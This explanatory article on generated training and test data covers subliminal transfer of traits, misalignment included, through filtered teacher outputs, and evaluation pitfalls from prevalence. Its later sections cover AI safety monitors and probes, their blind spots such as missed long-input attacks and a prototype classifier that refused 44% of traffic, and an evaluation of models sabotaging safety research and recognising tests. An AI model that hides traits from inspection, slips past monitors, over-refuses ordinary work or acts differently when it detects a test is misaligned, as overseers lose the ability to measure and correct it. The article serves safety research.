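Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code makes it *misaligned*, meaning that it gives harmful answers, such as endorsing violence, to unrelated questions. They had this teacher write number lists and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of teachers that were not misaligned. In another test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school maths problems. The filter removed 56% of the solutions, including every wrong answer and anything a language model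 judged even slightly suspect, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues looked for the traits in the data by reading the most frequent outputs and asking a language model to classify the lists, which it did no better than chance. They also put the lists into a model's prompt instead of training it on them, and the model's preferences didn't change.

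### The argument from shared starting weights

A theorem in the same paper explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from identical weights, or parameters. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly J d, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to close that gap, measured by squared error, its own weights change in proportion to JᵀJ d. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is:

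d · (JᵀJ d) = |J d|²

The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative, and the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the inputs are lists of numbers. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change makes no difference to its outputs on those inputs. Otherwise, a small enough step also makes the student better at whatever the teacher was trained to do, such as favouring owls.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. It covers one tiny step in which the student copies the teacher's exact output, whereas the real students took many steps on sampled and filtered text. The owl teacher also got its preference from an instruction, so its weights hadn't changed, although teachers trained to have the preference produced similar results.

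The experiments were consistent with the idea that shared starting weights matter. In tests between different models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reliably passed preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that both started from the same weights.

### How general is the effect?

Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary sentences in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Their teacher, again GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

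The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so merely mentioning dolphins wasn't the cause. A few paraphrases had softened the insults, but a second automatic judge found this in fewer than 0.5% of them. No human checked the paraphrases systematically.

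*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is a fragile by-product of one training method. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and a setting called the *rank* determines how many. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers trained every weight. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves 50% of the time under the instructions it had trained with but 13% without any, close to the 9% for a model without this training.

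Later papers cast doubt on the dependence on LoRA. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, reproduced the pattern using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) as Nief and colleagues. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank, models trained at low ranks acquired the preference too. High ranks and full training still showed no transfer with 10,000 examples, but did with far more, up to a million for full training. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also found that transfer doesn't require LoRA. Nief and colleagues' result therefore seems right for small datasets and one learning rate, and these papers don't challenge their finding about standing instructions.

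In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), showed that shared starting weights aren't necessary either. They used Pythia, a family of small research models whose starting weights and order of training text are known. Teachers wrote number lists, and the researchers counted the students whose probability of naming the target animal was higher than that of every control student:

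| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even 19% is far more than chance would produce, so the transfer is real, but it is usually tiny without shared weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that shared weights are sufficient under its conditions, not that they are necessary. The largest rises between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that had damaged the student's general ability.

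When students learned from the teacher's full set of word probabilities instead of its finished text, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students built on the same model as their teacher no longer had a consistent advantage. But the probabilities include those of animal names that never appear in the text, and removing these names from the training signal greatly weakened the effect, so someone who inspected only the text would miss this part of the signal.

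### Which inspections might still work

In Pythia, much of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched the frequencies of its first numbers but had no pattern in their order. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. An inspector who also had lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher could therefore have found a difference by counting the numbers, but could not have told from the counts that it meant a liking for elephants. Counting would reveal less in OLMo, another family of research models, where the random lists kept only 5% to 36% of the transfer, and in GPT-4.1 nano, where shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

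In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe a method that can name the trait. They reasoned that a model should predict the lists best when given the teacher's hidden instruction, so they searched for the instruction that made the lists most predictable. Their method first finds a string of numbers that works as an instruction, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never named it.

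This is good evidence that inspection can reveal traits in the data, but the main test covered four animals and used the same model as teacher and inspector. The method also recovered traits from data that had not changed the student's behaviour, so finding a trait in the data doesn't prove that a model trained on it will inherit that trait.

Knowing the teacher's trait doesn't reliably show what the student will inherit either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the probabilities of 30 answers at a time. In 75% of their evaluations, another answer, often a related one, gained more probability than the teacher's own. A teacher told to like emerald could make its student favour green, so a test for emerald alone might understate what the student had learned.

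### What this means for base rates

These experiments show that checking the content of training data can miss a tendency that the student inherits. They tested preferences, misaligned behaviour and, in *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters. None of them gave a teacher a wrong idea of how common something is and then tested whether the student's estimate changed, so they don't show whether a student can inherit such an estimate in the same way.

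The closest result comes from multiple-choice questions. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether students pick up a teacher's habit of choosing a particular answer letter. Seven of eight models did, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. If "A" stood for urgent, a 10-point shift toward "A" would matter a great deal at a clinic where 5% of messages are urgent. But swapping the letters would show that the model had a habit of answering "A" rather than a belief that emergencies are common.

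The clinic's risk also depends on which models it uses. If a large commercial model writes the messages and a small, unrelated classifier learns from their text, the Pythia results suggest that little would pass between them by this route. A company that trains each version of a model on the previous version's output has more reason to worry. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations track where models and their training data come from. The clinic could easily record which model wrote each message.

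## When a generated test set gives the wrong answer

Inspecting training data can't establish what a model will learn from it, so the clinic also has to test the finished model. It has no labelled real messages, and the easy option is to set aside some of the generated ones for testing. But any error in the generator then affects both the training data and the test set, so the score doesn't reveal it. If both leave out patients who just feel "off" after changing pills, the score won't show that the model overlooks them, whereas a test on real cases would.

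Tests on real photographs can expose faults that aren't obvious in generated pictures. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make pictures of 200 kinds of object, then trained a classifier on each generator's pictures. When the prompts gave only the object's name, newer generators' pictures looked better and matched their prompts more closely, but classifiers trained on them tended to do worse on real photographs. They found that the newer generators make polished pictures within a narrow range. A test set from the same generator would share that narrow range, so it could miss the problem.

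### Four combinations of training and test data

| Training data | Test data | What the score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Generated | Whether the model has learned the generator's patterns |
| Generated | Real | Whether those patterns carry over to real cases |
| Real | Generated | Whether the generated cases are recognisable, and perhaps too easy |
| Real | Real | What a model can achieve without generated data |

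Comparing the two rows that use real test data shows how much training on generated data helps or hurts, as in the experiment with epilepsy letters. Training on real data and testing on generated data is less common but useful for diagnosing problems in the generated data. If a model trained on real photographs does well on generated ones, but a model trained on generated photographs fails on real ones, the generated categories are probably too neatly separated.

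Many developers of medical language models report results only for models trained and tested on generated text. Apartsin and Aperstein present thirteen case studies and acknowledge that almost all of them do this. In their study of messages from women recovering from caesareans, GPT-4o-mini wrote each message to match a severity given in the prompt. The same model, without further training, then sorted 750 test messages into four levels of severity with 98% accuracy, about the same as a classifier trained for the task. This shows that GPT-4o-mini can recover the severity it was given in the prompt, but it is very weak evidence of how well the model would sort messages from real patients.

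A stronger test uses messages from a second generator, or messages that people wrote for the purpose. A second generator can expose quirks of the first, such as a phrase it overuses, but not habits that both share. A bias toward typical patients is common among language models, so both generators may have it.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, proved that no test on generated data alone can rule out failure on kinds of case that the generator never produces. Let u be the share of real messages that are of such kinds. Then:

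real error = (1 − u) × error on covered kinds + u × error on missing kinds

At best, a generated test measures the error on covered kinds. If that error is 3% and u is 10%, the real error could be from 2.7% to 12.7%, and more generated messages would not narrow the range. Narrowing it requires real messages, as does estimating u.

Odunlami and colleagues showed that the worst case exists by constructing an image classifier that was wrong on at most 0.5% of generated images and on up to 99.25% of real ones. They built it to fail, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it. Among the ordinary models they tested, those that made fewer errors on generated images tended to make fewer on real ones. They also proved that a guarantee about performance on real data is still possible if most real cases lie close to a generated one and neither the model's output nor the true answer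 can change abruptly between similar cases. So a good score on generated data is usually some evidence of quality, but the clinic can't tell from that score whether its own model is an exception.

### Three questions for the same test set

Suppose the clinic is choosing between models A and B, and the generated messages are easier to classify than real ones. To keep the numbers simple, each model's sensitivity equals its specificity.

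| Question | Generated test, half urgent | Clinic, 5% urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | A (98% against 95%) | A (90% against 80%) |
| How accurate is A? | 98% | 90% |
| How many messages in 1,000 does A flag? | 500 | 140 |
| What share of A's flags are right? | 98% | 32% |

The test identifies the better model, but its other results are wrong. It can choose correctly between A and B as long as the easier messages don't raise the worse model's score above the better one's. Measuring A's accuracy requires the messages within each class to be as hard as real ones. Predicting how often events such as flags or missed emergencies will occur in use also requires the true prevalence of emergencies. Correcting the prevalence alone isn't enough. At 5% prevalence, the 98% figures imply 68 flags per 1,000 messages, 72% of them correct, which is still far from what the nurse would see.

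Even a comparison between two models can depend on prevalence if the measure combines results from both classes. Suppose one model has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and another has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When half the messages are urgent, the first model has the higher overall accuracy, at 90% against 87.5%. When 5% are urgent, the second model has the higher accuracy, at 94% against 85.5%. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately avoids the problem.

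### Does the ranking of models survive?

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) requires that a generated test at least rank models in the same order as a real test, even where its scores differ. Evidence on whether generated tests do this is mixed.

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied tests of search engines. These tests consist of queries, documents, and judgements of how relevant each document is to each query. Theirs had 82 queries. People wrote 51, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older language model, wrote 13. Both human experts and GPT-4 had judged the documents.

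GPT-4 rated documents more leniently than the experts did, particularly those the experts considered irrelevant. Using its judgements instead of the experts' raised scores by an estimated 0.207 on NDCG and 0.069 on MAP. These are two common measures that run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a search engine puts relevant documents near the top. The estimates are for traditional search systems and vary somewhat with the length and difficulty of the query.

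An error this large makes the absolute scores misleading, but it has little effect on the ranking if it raises every system's score equally. The rankings from generated and human tests agreed moderately to highly. Systems built on GPT models gained a further 0.032 on MAP, so the judge slightly favoured related models, which matters when two systems have similar scores. The extra gain on NDCG was smaller and not statistically significant. These results all come from a single collection of queries.

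*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared generated and human questions as tests of systems that look up documents before answering. The two sets of questions mostly ranked the settings similarly when only the document lookup varied, but their rankings disagreed substantially when different language models wrote the answers. GPT-4o had written the generated questions, and the researchers suspect that the questions' style favoured GPT-4o. Quirks of the questions should affect all settings of one model about equally, which keeps that comparison fair, but they can affect different models differently.

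A test set can also rank methods wrongly when no language model is involved. *SPBench* (2026) compares methods for cleaning up seismic recordings, which geologists use to map underground rock, on both simulated and field data. It measures agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of method pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The value of τ was 0.73 for removing random noise, 0.49 for filling in missing recordings, and 0.38 for suppressing waves that travel along the surface. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.38 means that 31% of pairs are in the wrong order on the simulated data, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers trained each method separately for each setting, so some of the disagreement may come from training rather than testing.

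### Small groups

Real test sets have a weakness of their own, which is that they contain few cases from small groups. If the clinic has 20 real messages from new mothers and its model's true accuracy on such messages is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. A generated test can have thousands of messages and almost no sampling error, but it has some bias, b. Roughly, the generated test gives the closer estimate when:

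b² < p(1 − p) / n

Here p is the true accuracy and n is the number of real cases. With a bias b of 5 points, the generated test is better until the clinic has 64 real messages from the group. But the clinic can't know b without real messages.

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, tried to keep the bias small by fitting a generator to the real test set itself and then producing more records for the small groups. This adds no new facts, but the generator can apply patterns from the whole dataset to a group with few members. They used tables of medical and financial records and checked the estimates against large sets of unseen real data. For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, the average error in the estimated accuracy was 11.9 points, compared with 20.3 for the real test records alone.

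Van Breugel and colleagues also tested models on cancer patients from a different country. Their generator learned from US patients and was given the distribution of some characteristics among UK patients. Tests on its records ranked seven kinds of model correctly for the UK and estimated their accuracy with an average error of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for the US test set. They caution that the method may fail with only a handful of real records, and that the user has to make the right assumptions about how the populations differ. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) adds theoretical support, with error bounds that help in choosing which generated samples to test on. These results are little evidence about the clinic's case, because a language model that writes messages from a prompt has no real test set to keep it close to the clinic's patients.

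Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, applied the idea to chest scans. Their generator learned from real CT slices labelled with age, sex and whether the patient had COVID-19. They used its output to test classifiers trained on other real slices:

| Measure | Real test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
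| AUC | 0.9996 | 0.9985 |
| Sensitivity | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| F1 | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Positive predictive value | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.984 | 0.949 |

The last measure, Matthews correlation, is the correlation between predicted and true labels. The first three measures differ by less than one percentage point, and the other three by 1.8 to 3.5 points. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the other measures also depend on the threshold. The classifier's usual threshold suited the generated slices less well. Choosing the threshold on real validation data instead nearly halved the gap in F1 and Matthews correlation.

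The classifier made about 4 errors per 1,000 real slices and 13 per 1,000 generated ones, so a difference of about one percentage point meant roughly three times as many errors. The generated test was harder than the real one here, so a developer can't assume that such tests always overstate a model's accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a generated test set and a smaller real one against a large set of real slices, which they treated as the truth. In groups with fewer than 1,500 slices in the smaller real test, the generated test was more accurate, with an error in the Matthews correlation of 0.081, compared with 0.183 for the real test. In larger groups the real test was more accurate, with an error of 0.070, compared with 0.178 for the generated test. Each patient supplied about 90 slices on average, so 1,500 slices correspond to only about 17 patients, and sampling error plausibly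 dominates below that.

But the study's design favours the generated test. The generator had learned from 62,829 real slices, and about 70% of the slices in the large reference set came from the same pool. A hospital with that many labelled slices could test on them instead. A separate classifier also identified the intended age group, out of five, in only about a third of the generated slices. The classifier may be inaccurate, but the slices labelled "under 20" may also not look like those of young people. The study ranks groups of patients, and its researchers leave open whether generated slices could also rank classifiers.

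A large generated test set can also create false confidence about the groups it is supposed to cover. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) describes an evaluation of face recognition that used faces created with commercial software. The set had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance. But most of the faces were White, even though the request was for race to vary at random, and the software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

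Whitney and Norman also discuss a Microsoft collection of 100,000 artificial faces built from scans of 511 people, of whom 30 were Black men. A developer could generate thousands of faces from those 30 scans and get a very small standard error, but the faces would still be based on only 30 people, with varied hair, expressions and clothing. Whitney and Norman's examples show that this risk exists, but they don't measure how much it would change an accuracy estimate.

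### A symptom checker tested on generated patients

In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that tells patients whether to seek immediate care, arrange a routine appointment or look after themselves. They generated 800 cases from a nurses' handbook for telephone triage, kept 772, and had a simulated patient answer the tool's questions in each one. At least three physicians judged the urgency of every case without seeing the tool's advice.

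Unlike most generated tests, this one therefore has labels that don't come from the generator's instructions. The researchers generated 100 cases to be suitable for self-care, but the physicians put only 59 in that category, a drop too large for the 28 removed cases to explain.

The tool gave advice that was not urgent enough in 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9%, and so missed its target of under 5%. But in the 312 urgent cases on which all the physicians agreed, it did so only 3 times, or 1.0%. The remaining 94 cases therefore account for 25 of the errors, a rate of 27%. The overall figure depends heavily on how many cases are clear-cut:

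| Share of urgent cases that are clear-cut | Share the tool would miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5% |
| 77% (as in the study) | 6.9% |
| 50% | 14% |

Nobody knows which row matches real patients. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that generated cases may over-represent typical presentations, the same spectrum bias that has misled evaluations of medical tests. That would make the 6.9% too low. They also point out that their set included many borderline cases, which is a strength, but the share of such cases depended on how they built the set.

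The study's mix of categories also affects its other results. The tool passed the test for excessive caution because its advice was too urgent in only 11% of the less urgent cases, under the limit of 30%. The rate was 5.6% for cases that needed a routine appointment and 39% for those that needed only self-care, but the study included about five times as many routine-appointment cases. If four-fifths of the less urgent patients in real use needed only self-care, the overall rate would be 32%, above the limit.

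The tool sent 51% of the generated patients to immediate care. With the same error rates, it would send about 7% in a population where 5% of patients were urgent, 45% needed an appointment and 50% needed self-care. The researchers deliberately included many urgent cases and say that the mix doesn't represent any real population, so hospitals can't use the 51% to plan for how many patients to expect.

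### Generated survey respondents

Some researchers now ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. This is a demanding use of generated data because a survey is meant to measure rates, such as the share of people who would buy a product, and relationships, such as whether more engaged employees perform better.

*Plausible but Not Valid* compared 37 models with 263 employees of Lithuanian organisations who had answered 68 questions about change at work, engagement and performance. Each model received a real employee's profile and answered as that person. The models often got the direction of relationships right. Switching a profile between a non-managerial and a managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. For education, the shift was 0.33, compared with a difference of 0.44 among real employees.

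The generated data matched the human data much less closely on other properties. The standard deviation of a single respondent's answers averaged 0.79 in the generated data and 1.19 in the human data. The generated data also showed a significant indirect effect (one attitude influencing another through a third) in four of seven cases where the human data showed none. A researcher relying on the generated answers would have reported four findings that the human data doesn't support.

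The researchers also trained prediction models on generated answers and tested them on people. These models had an R² of −0.14, compared with 0.28 for models trained on human answers. R² is the share of variation that a model explains, and a negative value means that predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate. The best language model scored 0.81 for overall similarity to the human data. A simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

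A close overall match can hide such problems. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) collects several examples. Argyle and colleagues found correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between generated and real political answers overall, but about 0.02 among independents in 2020. Bisbee and colleagues estimated the same statistical relationships from real and generated answers and found that 48% of the coefficients differed significantly. Of those, 32% (about 15% of all coefficients) had the opposite sign.

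### Correcting the answers with a small human sample

Tigre and Souto separate two errors, which they call "wrong WHO" and "wrong WHAT". Suppose the clinic wants to know how many patients would use an online triage service. Half of its patients are over 60. In reality, 30% of them and 50% of younger patients would use it, for an overall rate of 40%. Only 20% of the generated patients are over 60, and the model answers "yes" for 50% of the older ones and 70% of the younger ones, for an overall rate of 66%. The error of 26 points splits into:

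- wrong WHO: the generated age mix with real answers gives 46%, which is 6 points too high;
- wrong WHAT: the generated answers add another 20 points.

Reweighting the generated patients to the right age distribution lowers the estimate to 60% but can't lower it further. Prevalence correction has the same limit when the cases within a class are wrong.

Tigre and Souto propose three checks, starting with the least demanding, which tests whether the generated people cover the real population. They give each generated person a weight, w, so that the panel matches the population, and calculate the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example, this is 64% of the panel. They consider anything above 10% adequate and advise giving up below 1%.

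The next check is whether several language models rank groups of people similarly. A rank correlation below 0.5 is a reason to stop. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may share a bias.

The last check requires real answers. Within each group, the researcher fits a line that predicts real answers from generated ones. Its slope should be between 0.5 and 1.5. In an invented example with 200 real customers, one group has a slope of 1.12 and passes, while another has 0.73 and needs correction. A third has 0.48, so the company should ignore the generated answers for that group. With 200 people divided among several groups, though, 0.48 would be hard to distinguish from 0.5. The researcher should also compare the averages, because a constant error doesn't affect the slope. If the model overstated everyone's interest by 20 points, the slope could still be 1.

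The correction combines generated answers for everyone invited to a survey with real answers from those who reply. In its simplest form:

corrected average = average generated answer + average of (real − generated) among those who reply

If the clinic generates an answer for each of its 10,000 actual patients, 60% of the answers are yes. It then invites 200 patients at random, and all of them reply. The model predicted that 60% of this group would say yes, but only 40% do, so the clinic subtracts the 20-point error and gets a corrected figure of 40% for all its patients. Tigre and Souto's version of this correction also adjusts for who is likely to reply and for how well the generated answers predict the real ones.

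The 200 replies alone would also have given 40%, so the generated answers are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. If their correlation with the same people's real answers is r, adding them to a random sample of n people makes the estimate about as precise as one from n / (1 − r²) people. Peng and colleagues, whom Tigre and Souto cite, found a correlation of only 0.20 even for models that had 500 or more of each person's earlier answers. At that correlation, the 10,000 generated answers improve the estimate about as much as increasing the number of real replies from 200 to 208.

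The correction can fail when people don't respond. In simulations where replying depended only on recorded characteristics, the error stayed below 0.03 as long as the researchers had correctly modelled either who replies or what people answer. When replying depended on the answer itself, for example because people who dislike a service ignore surveys about it, the error was about 0.23 and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. The method also needs a record of everyone invited, including those who never replied. A correction for the whole population can also increase the bias for some groups. In work by Krsteski and colleagues that Tigre and Souto cite, one such correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%.

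The clinic can't use this correction for its triage model, because the correction pairs each generated answer with a real person's answer, and a generated message has no real counterpart. The clinic has to label some real messages and test the model on them directly. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) also concludes that real test data is needed in engineering, where each evaluation may require running a physical robot. It looks for ways to judge a synthetic dataset with as few of these evaluations as possible.

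## Monitors and behavioural tests for AI systems built on generated examples

The clinic can wait for real urgent messages to arrive, but a company that wants its chatbot to refuse help with chemical weapons can't sensibly wait for real requests, which are rare, private and dangerous to answer. Real examples of an AI agent sabotaging its own work are also scarce, and collecting them may mean letting the harm happen. So developers generate examples. They use them to train *monitors*, which flag conversations or actions for blocking or review, and to build behavioural tests, which put a model in an invented situation and record what it does.

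### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. On a generated test set with equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives its positive predictive value, which engineers call *precision*:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005) ≈ 99.5%

If one in 10,000 real conversations is harmful, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. The monitor flags 95 of those and about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 95 / 5,095, or about 2%.

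For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. To confirm a rate that low, a developer would need about 32,000 harmless conversations without a single false flag, because a monitor that flags none of n harmless conversations could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 3/n. A generator could write that many in an afternoon, but they would test the monitor only on the kinds of conversation the generator produces when asked for harmless ones.

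Low precision matters much less if a flag only triggers a closer look than if every flag blocks a user. Checking 5,095 flagged conversations with a slower, more accurate model takes far less compute than checking a million.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's safety classifiers are the best-documented case of monitors trained on generated data and then run on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model that had not been given the usual refusal training wrote requests and answers for each category, which the researchers translated and paraphrased to add variety. They also used a pool of harmless examples, none of which came from customers' conversations.

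The prototype would have been unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Another version, restricted to chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

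The 44% is partly due to the researchers' deliberate choice to make the prototype strict, and not only to the generated data. The three systems also followed different rules, so the improvement has no single cause. But one of the main changes was a much longer list of harmless categories, which Sharma and colleagues call essential for limiting needless refusals. The original list had probably left out much of what people ordinarily ask about.

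For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers also changed the thresholds, setting them partly on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The classifiers still learned what harmful content looks like from generated data, but real conversations helped determine how readily they flagged it. This corrects the average false-alarm rate but not the rate for every kind of question. False alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, where harmless requests most resemble restricted ones.

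Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, generated data the same way and again used WildChat for calibration. They set both the older design and a new one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the new one 0.038%. Refusal rates on real conversations from another company's chatbot were therefore within a factor of three of those on Anthropic's traffic, a much closer match than with the prototype's thresholds.

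The final system ran in the background on a month of real traffic, without blocking anyone, and flagged 0.05% of queries. That is about a third less than the older design's 0.073%, which is a fairer baseline than the earlier 0.38% used in the paper. The larger improvements were lower compute use and greater resistance to attack.

The flag rate also limits precision, the share of flags that are correct. With a flag rate of 0.05%, if one query in 10,000 were harmful, at most 20% of flags could be correct (0.01% / 0.05%). Nobody outside the company knows what share of queries is actually harmful.

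Real traffic is good for measuring false alarms because nearly all of it is harmless, but poor for measuring sensitivity because nobody knows which harmful conversations the monitor missed. Both teams therefore measured sensitivity on attacks made for the purpose. The chemical-weapons version refused over 95% of constructed attempts, all of kinds held out from its training, while the same chatbot without classifiers refused 14%. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts against the 2026 system and found one serious weakness. These are reasonable measures of resistance to determined attackers, but they don't show what share of harmful requests in ordinary use the systems would catch.

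### Probes trained on invented conversations

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its early examples relied too heavily on a few telltale words, so the researchers had it generate situations and then write messages about each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also discarded examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

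The probes transferred well to six other datasets, five of which contained real text such as medical notes, with an average AUC above 0.91. The generated examples were evidently similar enough to real ones for a probe to rank most real cases correctly. The probes still depended somewhat on single words, since a harmless question about a food delivery was flagged because it mentioned "emergency exit doors".

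The ranking results look better than the results at a usable threshold. With false positives held to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. Half the test cases were high-stakes, which implies that about 98% of the probe's flags were correct. If 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, only about 30% of its flags would be correct.

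Even the 43% may be too high for ordinary use. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each test conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed those with middling scores or uncertain ratings. Leaving out ambiguous cases can inflate a probe's measured performance, a problem known as spectrum bias. GPT-4o also labelled the training data, so a probe could score well by learning how that particular model applies the label "high-stakes". This is a smaller concern, because people who labelled samples by hand mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

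Adding 32 real, labelled samples from the setting where the probe would be used greatly improved its AUC. Even with 256 such samples, probes trained on both real and generated data beat probes trained on the real samples alone.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that went worse at first. The probes, built for Google's Gemini models, detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They were trained on short inputs, a mix of requests chosen by security experts, real traffic and generated conversations of several turns. For one test, the researchers made long inputs by surrounding requests with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

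| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design, short training inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard design, long inputs added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| New design, short training inputs | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The standard probe takes a weighted average over the whole input, and when trained on short inputs it worked badly on very long ones. The new design scores short stretches of text separately and keeps the highest score. It did nearly as well as the probe trained on long inputs, which had cost 22 times as much to train.

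This is conditional shift, so correcting the prevalence would not have helped a probe that missed seven in eight of the long attacks. A test set with the same range of lengths as the training data would not have revealed the problem either. However, the long inputs are constructed, so the 3.0% measures the new design's performance on one way of constructing long text, and people's real long inputs may differ.

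Kramár and colleagues also accounted for the rarity of attacks when they chose the threshold, giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, there are 9,999 harmless requests for each attack, so this weighting treats a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. A team that expected attacks to be more common would need different weights to keep the same ratio between the two errors.

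### When a model recognises the test

In a behavioural test, the generated part is mostly context: who the user is, what the task involves and how the software responds. If that context is unrealistic, the model may detect this and act differently, which can change the result. This problem has no counterpart in the clinic, where measuring an urgent message doesn't change it.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models working as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They began with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the output of every program the tested model runs. Its scenes were often unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so the researchers built a version that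 closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

A model can recognise a test by its surroundings or by its task. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues took logs of their institute's use of Claude Code, had a language model summarise the tasks, and re-enacted those tasks in the simulation. They showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

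The same simulation was less convincing in the invented sabotage scenarios, where every model tested tended to pick out the simulated transcript. The new version was still an improvement on the original Petri. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios run in both systems, it chose the original version as more like a test 74% of the time.

This suggests that developers can simulate the surroundings well, and that models recognise the test from the invented task. The result is good but incomplete evidence that scenarios built from real logs are harder to recognise. The sabotage scenarios differed from the logged tasks in subject as well as origin, and the experiment didn't include invented tasks on ordinary subjects. The logs also came from one organisation using one model. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because few models are yet given work as sensitive as the scenarios describe.

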